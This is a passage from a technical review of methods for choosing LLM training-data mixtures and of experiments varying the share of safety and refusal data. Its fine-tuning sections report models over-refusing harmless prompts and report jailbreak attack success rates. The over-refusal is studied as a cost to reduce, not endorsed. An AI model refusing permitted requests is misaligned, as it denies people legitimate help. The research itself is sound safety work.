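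*Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes CLIMB's rounds as usually using 64 mixtures, then 32, then 16, with the later rounds concentrating on mixtures already predicted to perform well. The predictor therefore becomes most accurate for the mixtures the developer will choose from.

### How many runs Olmix needs

The developers of Olmo 3 chose its pretraining mixture with a method of this kind. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests its design decisions one at a time, mostly on web text divided into 24 topics. The target models had 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens.

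They scored models on 52 tasks in bits per byte, the negative log probability the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower scores are better. This score suits tiny models because the probability they give to a correct answer can rise long before they produce one.

For each task i, Olmix fits a log-linear function of the shares α₁ to αₘ:

predicted score on task i = cᵢ + exp(bᵢ₁α₁ + bᵢ₂α₂ + … + bᵢₘαₘ)

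The constant cᵢ is a floor that no mixture can get below, and each coefficient b describes how one source affects the distance from that floor. Suppose the coefficients for a coding task are −2 for code and 0 for web pages. Moving 10% of the mixture from web pages to code multiplies the distance from the floor by exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. Moving another 10% multiplies it by 0.82 again, so each move helps less than the one before.

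The function has m coefficients and one constant, so fitting it takes at least m + 1 runs. Chen and colleagues tried one to five times that number, with 6, 12, 18 and 24 topics. The error depended almost entirely on the multiple, not the number of topics, and was close to zero when the multiple was three or more. They therefore recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs, which is 75 for 24 sources and 54 for 17 sources, for which RegMix used 512. Earlier researchers had assumed that the number of runs must grow with the square of the number of sources.

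Part of the difference from RegMix comes from the choice of function. A sum of power laws fit best with only 25 runs. The log-linear function fit best with 75 or more, while LightGBM still did not fit well with 118. Papers that recommend different functions may each be right for the number of runs they used.

Proxy size mattered too. Chen and colleagues trained small proxies and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the resulting rankings of the mixtures. The rank correlation was 0.73 with 1-million-parameter proxies and about 0.89 or higher with proxies of at least 15 million parameters. They chose 30-million-parameter proxies, which were used for Olmo 3. Training 75 of them takes about 0.004% of the computation used to pretrain Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model.

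An exact solver found the mixture with the lowest (best) predicted score, but the 1-billion-parameter models did better with a mixture pulled part of the way back towards proportional shares. Searching for the best prediction tends to find mixtures whose predicted scores are too good, and a penalty for departing from proportional shares limits the harm. The penalty also works against small sources. At its recommended strength, raising a source from 0.01% of the mixture to 1% is worthwhile only if it improves the average score by about 0.002 bits per byte.

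Olmix also limits repetition, which the earlier many-run methods did not. A mixture can draw at most k times the tokens available in each source, and Chen and colleagues used k = 4. They got better results by applying the limit only when choosing the final mixture. Applying it to the proxy models as well worsened the average score from 0.765 to 0.786 (lower is better), probably because the runs then covered a narrower range of mixtures.

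A developer's list of sources rarely stays fixed, so Chen and colleagues studied how to update a mixture when the list changes. Their main method freezes the proportions among the unchanged sources and treats them as a single source. Over five updates that ended with 64 sources, this kept 95% of the gain from recomputing the whole mixture, with 74% fewer runs.

The same trick would reduce the number of runs needed to add one safety source to an existing mixture. Only the bundle and the new source would need weights, so the rule of thumb gives nine runs. But the trick works well only if the new source and the bundle mostly affect different tasks. Borderline data and ordinary instruction data probably both affect how readily a model answers, so the old proportions may no longer be the best.

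### LinMix and the case for a straight line

A linear function might be enough. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) argues that the expected result of a proxy run is linear in the mixture shares, and that researchers needed more complicated functions mainly because they tried the wrong mixtures.

The argument starts with single pieces of text. Suppose that each sequence s in the training set changes the loss on the target by a fixed amount βₛ, whatever else is in the set. The loss after training on a set S is then:

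loss(S) = Σ βₛ over all s in S, plus random noise

Now let a run use b sequences in total, of which bαₖ come from source k, drawn at random without repeats. If source k contains nₖ sequences, each has a probability of bαₖ/nₖ of being in the run. Multiplying each effect by its probability and adding up gives:

expected loss = Σₖ αₖ · bμₖ

Here μₖ is the average effect of a sequence from source k. The coefficient bμₖ is also the expected loss of a run on that source alone.

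The algebra is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the first assumption. Baniecki and colleagues base it on earlier experiments in which a linear function predicted results well, but they do not prove it. This assumption rules out any case in which one kind of text makes another more useful, as refusal data may do for borderline data. The derivation also assumes that no text repeats and that all runs have the same length.

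LinMix changes which mixtures the developer tries. Each source has a cap, usually set so that the full-size run will not repeat any text. For one run, LinMix puts the sources in random order and fills each to its cap until the mixture is complete. For the next, it reverses the order. Almost every source is therefore either at its cap or absent, which makes its effect as easy as possible to detect. Dirichlet mixtures that respect the caps tend to stay close to proportional shares when there are many sources. In one comparison, scores varied only one-fifth as much across these mixtures as across LinMix's, which left the regression little variation to fit.

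In an invented example of the fit, the sources are an encyclopedia, code and refusals, each capped at 50%, and the target is again a set of factual questions.

| Mixture | Target loss |
|---|---|
| Half encyclopedia, half code | 2.8 |
| Half encyclopedia, half refusals | 3.1 |
| Half code, half refusals | 3.3 |

The only coefficients that fit all three rows are 2.6 for the encyclopedia, 3.0 for code and 3.6 for refusals. The best mixture under the caps is half encyclopedia and half code, with no refusals. A linear rule always sets each source to its cap or to zero, except for one source that may take up the remainder. A developer who expects the right share of refusals to be around 2% could get that figure from the rule only by setting the cap there.

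This all-or-nothing answer brought no improvement in one of LinMix's own tests, which used 24 topics and targeted HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark. The plain linear rule put the whole mixture into four topics, and the resulting 1-billion-parameter model scored 54.3%, the same as with proportional shares. Baniecki and colleagues then replaced each share in the objective with its logarithm, so that each further increase in a source's share counts for less, and the score rose to 56.8%. RegMix scored 56.3% in the same test.

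The advantage was clearer when Baniecki and colleagues divided the text into 288 sources. After 1,024 runs, no function fitted to Dirichlet mixtures had a rank correlation above 0.39 with the measured scores, while the linear function fitted LinMix's mixtures well. The final model scored 61.5% on HellaSwag, compared with 55.0% for the best rival. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because they trained only one model on each final mixture. They also set up the competing methods themselves.

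### Averaging weights instead of training

MergeMix and DeMix avoid most of the training runs. The developer trains one model on each source, all from the same starting checkpoint, and then averages their parameters in the proportions of the mixture under test. The averaged model is used to approximate one trained on that mixture. With ten sources, the developer trains ten models, and testing each new mixture then requires only averaging and evaluation.

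In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain why this can work. If training changes the parameters only slightly, each source contributes its own gradient multiplied by its share, so adding the gradients during training or afterwards gives nearly the same result. The results differ only in second-order terms, which describe how training on one source changes the gradient of another.

A model with one parameter θ shows both cases. Source A has the loss 2θ², source B has the loss (θ − 1)²/2, and training starts at θ = 2, where the gradients are 8 and 1. After one step with a learning rate of 0.01, the model for A is at 1.92 and the model for B is at 1.99. Their average is 1.955, the same value that one step on an equal mixture gives. If all the models train until they stop improving, A's ends at 0 and B's at 1, so the average is 0.5. The model trained on the mixture ends at 0.2,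 because A's loss rises more steeply away from its minimum. The approximation should therefore hold for short training from a model that is already good, and get worse as training goes on.

Wang and colleagues kept to these conditions, using mid-training, a constant learning rate and about 5 billion tokens per source. The four sources were mathematics, code, instruction data, and a mix of web pages and other text. Their main model was a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, of which 1.4 billion are used for each token. They also trained models in full on 12 mixtures, and the ranking of these mixtures from merged models had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from full training. The correlation was lower for some abilities, at 0.80 for code and 0.72 for language understanding.

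The model trained on the mixture selected with MergeMix averaged 58.4 on the paper's benchmarks, compared with 58.1 for an adapted RegMix, 57.9 for a mixture the company's data team had tuned by hand, and 54.2 for proportional shares. The differences are small except for the one with proportional shares. MergeMix's larger advantage over manual tuning was in compute, since its search used 20 billion training tokens and the manual tuning used about 2 trillion.

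In *Decouple Searching from Training*, which introduces DeMix, Li and colleagues tried merging models earlier in training, when the parameters move further. They first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of general text, then trained a separate model from it for each of seven sources. Half of the data in each of these later runs was general text, which helps keep the models close enough to merge by averaging. Without the general text, the rank correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.65.

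Li and colleagues also trained 96 reference models, each on a different mixture and with 50 billion tokens, in one of the most demanding tests of any proxy. Merged models had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference models across general ability, code and mathematics. Ordinary proxies reached 0.53 with a similar training budget and needed about six times as many tokens to match merging.

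However, the correlation for merged models dropped to 0.59 among the best quarter of the reference models. For general ability it was zero, so merging was no help in ranking the best mixtures on that measure. Developers usually start with a reasonable mixture, so the correlation among good mixtures is more relevant to them than the correlation across all mixtures.

### Evidence on transfer

All proxy methods assume that small and large models rank mixtures the same way, which RegMix calls "rank invariance". The correlations in the table below are all relevant to this assumption, but some are stronger evidence than others. The two merging studies compared models of the same size, so their results are mostly about merging and provide little evidence on whether rankings hold across sizes.

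| Study | Proxy | Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, RegMix | "1 million" parameters | 1 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues, Olmix | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.73 |
| Chen and colleagues, Olmix | 30 million | 1 billion | 0.90 |
| Baniecki and colleagues, LinMix | 30 million | 60 and 100 million | 0.95 or higher |
| Wang and colleagues, MergeMix | merged, 8 billion | trained, 8 billion | 0.92 |
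| Li and colleagues, DeMix | merged, 1.7 billion | trained, 1.7 billion | 0.81 |

The proxies in the first two rows may have been different sizes, which could explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Chen and colleagues looked at RegMix's public code and found that its 1-million-parameter model has closer to 15 million parameters, which is in the range they consider reliable. Baniecki and colleagues put it at 27 million. RegMix's figure leaves out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up most of a very small model, so some of the gap is probably due to different ways of counting.

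None of these rank correlations involves a target model with more than 8 billion parameters. For larger models, developers have to extrapolate.

Two studies tested a finished mixture on a larger model. Wang and colleagues used the mixture from their 8-billion-parameter model to train one with 16 billion, and it again beat the hand-tuned mixture. But both models use 1.4 billion parameters for each token, so the step up was modest. Li and colleagues took the mixtures that each method had chosen at 1.7 billion parameters and used them to train models with 8 billion. DeMix still had the best average rank, which supports transfer in a broad sense, but some of the finer rankings changed. Of the four DeMix mixtures, the one that ranked third at the smaller size ranked first at the larger. Equal shares beat a hand-made mixture at the smaller size but lost to it at the larger.

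There is also reason to expect the best mixture to change with model size. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) trained models of three sizes on a mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. The loss on mathematics fell 2.4 times as much from the small model to the large one as from the small model to the medium one. For knowledge, the ratio was 4.3, so the largest model improved disproportionately on knowledge.

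Their explanation is that a model has a limited capacity, M, and training divides it among different kinds of content in whatever way lowers the training loss most. From this they derive a formula for the loss:

loss = C + Σᵢ Kᵢ / (sᵢ^aᵢ · M^bᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the share of content type i in the mixture, and the other letters are constants to fit. If the exponent bᵢ were the same for every type, increasing M would shrink all the terms by the same factor, and the best mixture for a small model would also be the best for a large one. If the exponents differ, the terms shrink at different rates, so the best mixture changes with M. For example, take two types with K and a equal to 1 and exponents b of 0.3 and 0.1. At M = 1 the best mixture contains 50% of each type. At M = 100 it contains only 39% of the first type, because the larger model has learned most of it.

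Li, Gu and Zhang fitted the formula to models that use 12 million to 150 million parameters per token, then applied it to a model that uses 1.2 billion per token and has 55 billion in total. As model size increased, the predicted best share of knowledge data rose and the shares of mathematics and code fell. With the mixture it predicted, the large model scored 53.2 on a weighted average of seven benchmarks. It scored 51.4 with a mixture chosen on small models without correcting for size, and 49.6 with the best mixture found by manual search.

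Ignoring model size therefore lowered the result by about two points in this test, but the uncorrected mixture still beat the hand-made one. The trend in the best shares is only predicted by the formula, since nobody searched for the best mixture at each size. The derivation also assumes that the share of each content type varies only mildly between mixtures. The choice between no refusals and 1% refusals is well outside that assumption. If refusals were their own content type, the formula would predict an infinite loss for a mixture without them.

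Their data had no safety source, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether larger models need a larger or smaller share of safety data. But Meta used different safety mixes for different sizes of Llama 3, which suggests that its developers did not expect one share to suit every size.

Proxies are less reliable for some abilities than for others. Tan and colleagues warn that proxies under 500 million parameters give noisy shares for industrial data, and Li and colleagues blame undertrained proxies for poor choices in mathematics and code. Olmix gets useful rankings from proxies with 30 million parameters partly because it scores the probability of a correct answer. A proxy that has to solve the problem will often score zero on every mixture, which makes the mixtures impossible to rank. A refusal rate measured on a model too small to follow instructions would have the same problem.

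The training settings are another source of error. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), Jiachen Wang and colleagues point out that researchers usually train all their proxies with identical settings, although the best settings depend on the data. They found that small changes to the settings can reverse which dataset appears better. They propose training the proxies with a lower learning rate, which brought the small-scale ranking of datasets much closer to that of large models tuned separately for each dataset.

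### Different targets, different mixtures

The methods often give the same text different shares of the mixture. The 2025 paper on Chameleon, a method that sets shares from numerical summaries of each source, reports that on one corpus DoReMi gave Common Crawl about 24% of the mixture and RegMix gave it about 92%.

Most of that gap probably comes from the methods' different goals. DoReMi has no target set, while RegMix's target was Common Crawl itself, and training on web pages is unsurprisingly a good way to predict web pages. Liu and colleagues chose this target because they found that loss on web text tracked benchmark scores better than loss on more reputable sources such as Wikipedia. But the 92% is a result for that narrow target, and a developer who cares about code or refusals has a different one.

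Methods can also disagree when the target is the same. Baniecki and colleagues gave LinMix, Olmix and RegMix the same 40 sources and three separate targets: HellaSwag, a coding test and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They then trained 4-billion-parameter models on the resulting mixtures. LinMix's mixtures differed strongly between targets, with more mathematics and science for GSM8K and more programming for the coding test, while RegMix's were similar for all three. On GSM8K, the model trained on LinMix's mixture scored 33.7% and the one trained on Olmix's scored 29.4%. The model trained on RegMix's scored only 13.5%, well below the 21.4% from proportional shares, even though the mixture was chosen for GSM8K.

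The target set used with Olmix for Olmo 3, a released model, has 52 tasks covering mathematics, code and commonsense questions. None of these three groups concerns safety, so refusal data could receive a share of the mixture only by improving results on those tasks.

The developer could add a safety task, such as the probability the model assigns to a good refusal. Olmix minimises the plain average over tasks, so one new task would have a weight of 1 in 53 (1.9%), and a mixture could do badly on it and still rank first. Wang and colleagues let the developer choose how much each ability counts. This solves the problem, but someone has to decide how much a point of safety should count relative to a point of mathematics.

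The small size of a safety source causes a further difficulty. In a Dirichlet sample centred on the amount of available text, a source with 0.02% of the tokens has a share close to zero in almost every run. LinMix would switch it between zero and its cap, but with a limit of four repeats the cap would be below 0.1%, and random variation between runs could easily hide the effect on the score. Li and colleagues had the same problem with ordinary sources when they divided their text more finely. Many of the sources ended up with very small shares, and Li and colleagues warn that the optimised values for these sources may mean little.

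## Experiments that vary the share of safety data in fine-tuning

The most direct way to choose the share of safety data is to fine-tune the same model several times with different amounts of it, then test each version for attack success and over-refusal. This sweep tests fully trained models, so it needs no gradient estimates or fitted functions. Fine-tuning sets are small enough that researchers can usually run the sweep on the target model instead of a proxy.

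### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta ran an early sweep of this kind in 2023 while developing Llama 2. Meta combined about 900,000 helpfulness examples with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a pool of about 100,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned the pretrained model on each of the six mixtures for two epochs.

These percentages are fractions of the pool. The 1% run had about 1,000 safety examples, or 0.1% of its mixture, and the 100% run's mixture was 10% safety data.

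The developers graded the answers with reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. As the amount of safety data rose, the mean safety score improved greatly and the mean helpfulness score stayed flat. The developers suggested that helpfulness stayed steady because 900,000 examples were already enough.

They also looked at the worst answers. A few terrible answers hardly change an average, so the lower end of the distribution is a better indicator of danger than the mean. Answers with very low safety scores gradually disappeared as safety data increased. However, the safety reward model missed many unsafe answers. On Meta's test set, 45% of them scored above a cut-off of 0.15. Unsafe answers may therefore have been more common than the shrinking tail of low scores suggests.

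False refusals increased with the amount of safety data. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on a set of 210 borderline prompts, which included a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The model sometimes had trouble with harmless prompts containing words such as "bomb". A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have missed nearly all of these false refusals.

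In 2024, Meta's developers compared many data mixtures for Llama 3 at two model sizes and plotted each one's violation rate against its false refusal rate. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to become about as safe. The larger model also achieved a better balance between the two rates, because it was better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones.

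If this pattern holds more widely, a safety share chosen on a small proxy model will be too high for the target model and will cause needless refusals. Two model sizes from one family are too few to estimate how much a developer should correct for this.

### Sixteen harmful prompts per mixture

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, varied the share of general data in the safety training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese. They had already fine-tuned the model on about 291,000 general examples. A separate safety stage then used 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to harmless requests, and enough general data to make up between 10% and 60% of the mixture. They trained six models and tested each on 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts.

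| General data | Refusals as a share of the mixture | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 30% | 59% | 16 of 16 | 5 of 34 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

The model trained with 20% general data also refused all 16 harmful prompts. Menezes and colleagues recommend 40% general data and say that over-refusal falls until that share reaches 50%, then rises.

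The fall from 11 wrong refusals to two is large enough to take seriously, but the rise at 60% is only two prompts, and each change in safety is only one. A perfect safety score is also weak evidence, because a model that answered 17% of harmful requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 16.

The project's final model allows a rough check on the noise. Its safety stage had 48.3% general data and the same numbers of refusals and helpful answers, so its mixture nearly matched the 50% run's. It refused 15 of the 16 harmful prompts and four of the 34 harmless ones, while the 50% run refused 14 and two. The results of these two runs differed by as much as those of the 50% and 60% runs. Menezes and colleagues acknowledge that the rise at 60% could be noise and that they trained only one model per mixture.

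They later tested the final model on 218 harmful prompts and 184 harmless ones. It refused 97.2% of the harmful prompts (95% confidence interval 94.1% to 98.7%) and 9.2% of the harmless ones (5.8% to 14.3%). An automatic check classified six answers to harmful prompts as non-refusals, but the researchers read them and found only one real safety failure. They did not repeat the sweep with these larger prompt sets, so only one mixture has figures this precise.

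The same project shows why a sweep should measure sampled answers. Before settling on fine-tuning with refusals, Menezes and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to give a preferred answer a higher probability relative to a rejected one. In one attempt, the model learned to favour the refusal in almost every training pair, but when it wrote its own answers, it refused none of the 16 harmful test prompts.

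### When more safety data makes a model less safe

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models that already had safety training on seven separate tasks, including school mathematics, medical questions, code and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, which came to about 72 safety examples for the mathematics task.

The safety examples came from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table gives the average attack success rate over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful prompts.

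| Model | No safety data | Random BeaverTails | Random Aegis | BeaverTails chosen by DataRx | Aegis chosen by DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 20.2% | 59.2% | 7.5% | 13.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 19.1% | 50.1% | 13.8% | 12.3% | 4.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 78.8% | 88.3% | 37.8% | 62.4% | 30.0% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails to the fine-tuning data made all three models less safe than using no safety data, while adding the same number of random examples from Aegis made all three safer. The share of safety data was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the examples.

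Llama 3's attack success rate was 20.2% without safety data and 59.2% with BeaverTails. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to noisy, low-quality examples in BeaverTails. Another method they tested kept only refusals of harmful requests and balanced them across types of harm. This reduced the rate with BeaverTails to 27.9%, so unsuitable examples explain much of the increase, but the rate was still higher than without safety data.

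They also varied the share while fine-tuning on the mathematics task. Attack success rose as they added more BeaverTails data. A little Aegis data lowered it sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again, possibly because the examples covered too few kinds of risk and the model overfitted to them. When attack success fell, over-refusal usually rose.

DataRx chooses examples that supply what a particular model lacks. It first records the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers computed at every layer, for 100 safe refusals and 100 harmful answers. It then averages the hidden states within each group to represent a typical refusal and a typical harmful answer. Any other answer's refusal score is its similarity to the typical refusal minus its similarity to the typical harmful answer, averaged over all layers.

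For each harmful request in the safety dataset, DataRx scores both the dataset's answer and the answer that the model gives on its own. It then ranks the examples by the gap:

gap = refusal score of the dataset's answer − refusal score of the model's own answer

Suppose the dataset's answers to two requests both score 0.4. The model's own answer to the first scores 0.35, a gap of 0.05, so that example would teach the model little. Its own answer to the second scores −0.2, a gap of 0.6, so DataRx ranks that example near the top.

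A simpler experiment supports this idea. Zhang and colleagues divided harmful requests from Aegis into those that a model already refused and those that it answered unsafely. They paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal, so only the requests differed. In all three models, attack success was lower after training on the requests that the model had answered unsafely than after training on those it had already refused.

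### Coverage and the number of examples

A dataset can also fail because it covers too few kinds of harm. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, measured coverage with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features respond to recognisable subjects, such as biological weapons or legal loopholes.

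They counted a feature as safety-related if it was active more often in safety data than in general data. They then built a training set one prompt at a time, always choosing the prompt that added the most new safety features per word. Dividing by the number of words keeps long prompts from being chosen simply because they cover more material.

In one test, they chose 1,200 examples from the same dataset either in this way or at random, keeping the share the same. On two sets of jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training, the unsafe rate was 24.3% and 19.7% with random examples, compared with 17.3% and 10.0% with the broader selection.

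Li and colleagues conclude that coverage matters more than size, which is partly supported by their comparison of full datasets with random samples of 2,400 examples. Fine-tuning a Llama model on all 19,000 TRIDENT-Edge examples instead of the sample lowered its average unsafe rate only from 2.3% to 2.0%. With WildJailbreak, using all 262,000 examples lowered the unsafe rate from 17.7% to 10.7% and over-refusal from 36.8% to 28.5%. The extra examples helped more with WildJailbreak, perhaps because it is more varied.

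### Political refusals and borderline data

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer ordinary questions about politics. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 manipulation requests paired with refusals that the model had generated itself, and included no harmless requests.

After four passes through the data, the model refused 85% of harmful political requests, up from 9%. The training also affected subjects that were not in the data. On three general sets of harmful prompts, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model also refused 74% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%.

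The XSTest result suggests that much of the fall in unsafe answers came from refusing anything that looked risky. López-Ávila and colleagues say they cannot separate the safety gain from the extra refusals.

The experiments compared different kinds of harmless data added to a large set of refusals, but did not test a series of shares between 0% and 100%. One comparison added about 5,000 harmless requests to about 32,000 refusals. Over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% when another model had written the answers to the harmless requests, and 5.2% when Qwen3-8B, the model being fine-tuned, wrote them and a filter checked that they were not refusals. The two sets had the same share of harmless data and nearly the same requests. The rate of unsafe answers rose modestly with Qwen3-8B's own answers.

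López-Ávila and colleagues also created pairs of similar political requests, one harmful and one harmless, and added about 5,000 of the harmless ones to the training data. On 1,539 new pairs, wrongful refusals of the harmless request fell from 32.9% to 4.2%. Correct refusals of the harmful request fell less, from 91.9% to 87.7%. A developer who expects mostly harmless political questions would probably accept this tradeoff, while one who expects many attempts at manipulation might not.

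Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they divided a fixed total of 2,400 examples between safety data and borderline data:

| Training set | Average unsafe rate | Average over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half safety, half borderline | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Borderline data only | 27.4% | 18.1% |

Replacing half of the safety data with borderline data halved over-refusal and added 2.3 percentage points to the unsafe rate. Replacing the other half reduced over-refusal much less and added another 23 percentage points to the unsafe rate. The best mixture probably contains both kinds of data, but three tested mixtures are too few to tell whether 30% or 70% borderline data would be better than 50%.

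Small additions can also fix specific errors. An earlier version of the Manacá model wrongly refused eight of the 34 harmless prompts, including some about helping a friend in crisis. Menezes and colleagues increased the number of helpful answers in the mixture from 145 to 280, partly by repeating good examples about crises, and the wrong refusals fell to four. The share of refusals in the mixture only fell from about 45% to 44%, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement.

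### Refusals and reasons

The wording of the safety answers matters even when the requests stay the same. In the main experiments of *Refuse without Refusal*, every training set had 1,024 general examples and the same 256 harmful requests, so safety data made up 20% of each set. The researchers changed only the answers to the harmful requests. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The harmless test prompts come from XSTest and the harmful ones from MaliciousInstruct.

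| Form of the safety answers | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 2% |
| Reasons, then refusal sentence | 60% | 4% |
| Reasons only, in general terms | 66% | 2% |
| Reasons only, original wording | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 80% | 5% |

Without the refusal sentence, the model answered 71% of the harmless prompts instead of 39%. It also answered 6% of the harmful prompts instead of 2%. That increase is small next to the gain in helpfulness, but it triples the rate that safety developers most want to keep low. On four sets of jailbreak prompts, the average rate of harmful answers was about the same without the refusal sentence (20%) as with it (21%). A Mistral model showed the same pattern, answering 75% of the harmless prompts instead of 49%.

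The model seems to refuse too much partly because all the refusals begin alike. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before every set of reasons, the model answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 39% to 55%. A developer whose model refuses too much might therefore improve it more by rewriting the refusals than by using fewer of them.

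### The general data in the mixture

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) kept 4,000 safety examples in every run and varied the number of general examples from 4,000 to 20,000, which lowered the safety share from 50% to 17%. With more general data, the models lost less of their general ability but gained less safety.

The results also depended on the source of the general data. Mixing in LIMA, a small set of hand-picked instructions, gave the largest safety gains and the largest losses in ability. Mixing in OpenOrca, a much larger collection, gave smaller gains and losses.

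Mou and colleagues then compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters without changing the original ones. The results below are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. WildJailbreak here is a set of test prompts, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Safety share | Attack success on WildJailbreak | MMLU score |
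|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.3% | 54.5 |
| Full, safety data only | 100% | 0.05% | 9.3 |
| Full, with 12,000 general examples | 25% | 15.3% | 63.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 100% | 0.45% | 53.5 |

Mou and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on safety data alone drastically lowered a model's MMLU score. When they read the answers, they saw that models trained this way often refused harmless requests. Training with LoRA on the same data made the model almost as safe and lowered its MMLU score by only one point. A researcher comparing different safety shares would therefore choose a much lower share with full fine-tuning than with LoRA.

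Mou and colleagues see LoRA as a way to avoid searching for a good mixture. The study by López-Ávila and colleagues suggests caution, because they also used LoRA and trained on refusals alone, and their model refused 74% of the safe XSTest prompts. Their models and datasets were different, and they used about ten times as many refusals. But the tests in the table do not include harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a model can refuse these while keeping its score on knowledge questions.

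General data does not always prevent over-refusal, even in large amounts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model learns to associate refusing with the harmless parts of harmful requests. For example, a request to steal documents from a locked filing cabinet also mentions an office, a cabinet and some documents. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to keep the harmless details but remove the harmful intent, and paired the rewrites with helpful answers.

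Xue and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had no safety training. They combined refusals with either 248 of these matched examples or about 22,000 general instructions. With the general instructions, the model refused 57% of ordinary requests and 96% of school mathematics problems. With the matched examples, it refused 21% and 1%. The matched set was about one-ninetieth the size but did far more to prevent over-refusal, though attack success on three benchmarks rose from 0–1.4% to 2.1–8.0%. They counted refusals by looking for set phrases, a crude method that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in mathematics.

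### What a sweep can establish

In a controlled sweep, all the runs start from the same model and differ only in the amount of safety data, so any difference in behaviour beyond random variation between runs is due to that amount. This is stronger evidence of the data's effect than a comparison of models from different companies, which differ in many other ways.

The shares in a mixture must add up to one, however, so a developer cannot change one share and leave all the others as they were. The researchers dealt with this in different ways:

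| Sweep | Held fixed | Varied | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 900,000 helpfulness examples | 0 to 100,000 safety examples | 0% to 10% |
| Menezes and colleagues | 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers | about 200 to 2,700 general examples | 76% down to 34% |
| Mou and colleagues | 4,000 safety examples | 4,000 to 20,000 general examples | 50% down to 17% |
| Li and colleagues | 2,400 examples in total | safety or borderline data | 0%, 50% and 100% |

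In the second and third rows, the training set grew as the safety share fell, so the runs with a low safety share probably also had more training steps. These sweeps cannot separate the effect of the safety share from the effect of the extra steps. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the total number of examples, but they replaced each safety example they removed with a borderline one, so their results show the combined effect of removing safety examples and adding borderline ones.

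The table also shows why a share that works well in one project can't be copied to another. Menezes and colleagues recommend a mixture in which about half of the examples are refusals, while safety data never exceeded 10% in the Llama 2 sweep. Much of this difference comes from how the developers divided training into stages. If we include the 291,000 general examples from Manacá's previous stage, refusals made up only about 0.5% of its fine-tuning data.

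Absolute numbers of safety examples do not transfer well between models either. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which over-refusal increased once a model was trained on more than about 2,000 safety examples. Llama 2 was trained on 50 times as many, mixed with far more helpfulness data, but refused almost no ordinary prompts.

The same dataset can affect two models differently. With the 2,400 examples from Li and colleagues, the Llama model had an average unsafe rate of 4.4% and an over-refusal rate of 27.7%. For a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, the rates were 9.7% and 15.9%. To get the same balance in both models, a developer would presumably need more safety data for Qwen and more borderline data for Llama.

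Choosing the best balance from a sweep also requires a judgment about how much each rate matters. Menezes and colleagues combined the two rates into one score, weighting them equally, and the mixtures with 30%, 40% and 50% general data scored almost the same (92.1, 92.5 and 90.7). A developer who cared twice as much about harmful answers might choose the 30% mixture from the same results.

### Whether safety survives later training

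These sweeps tested each model soon after its safety training. If developers then train the model to be more helpful, it may lose some of that safety, and the evidence is mixed on how much.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on seven harmless tasks at two learning rates, and safety got worse in many of these runs. Their results are less reassuring than the earlier research they describe, which found that people were unlikely to make a model harmful by accident when fine-tuning it for a specific task. The damage was much greater at the higher learning rate, which was ten times the lower one, for all three models and most tasks. The higher rate also usually gave better results on the task itself, so an ordinary user would have a good reason to choose it.

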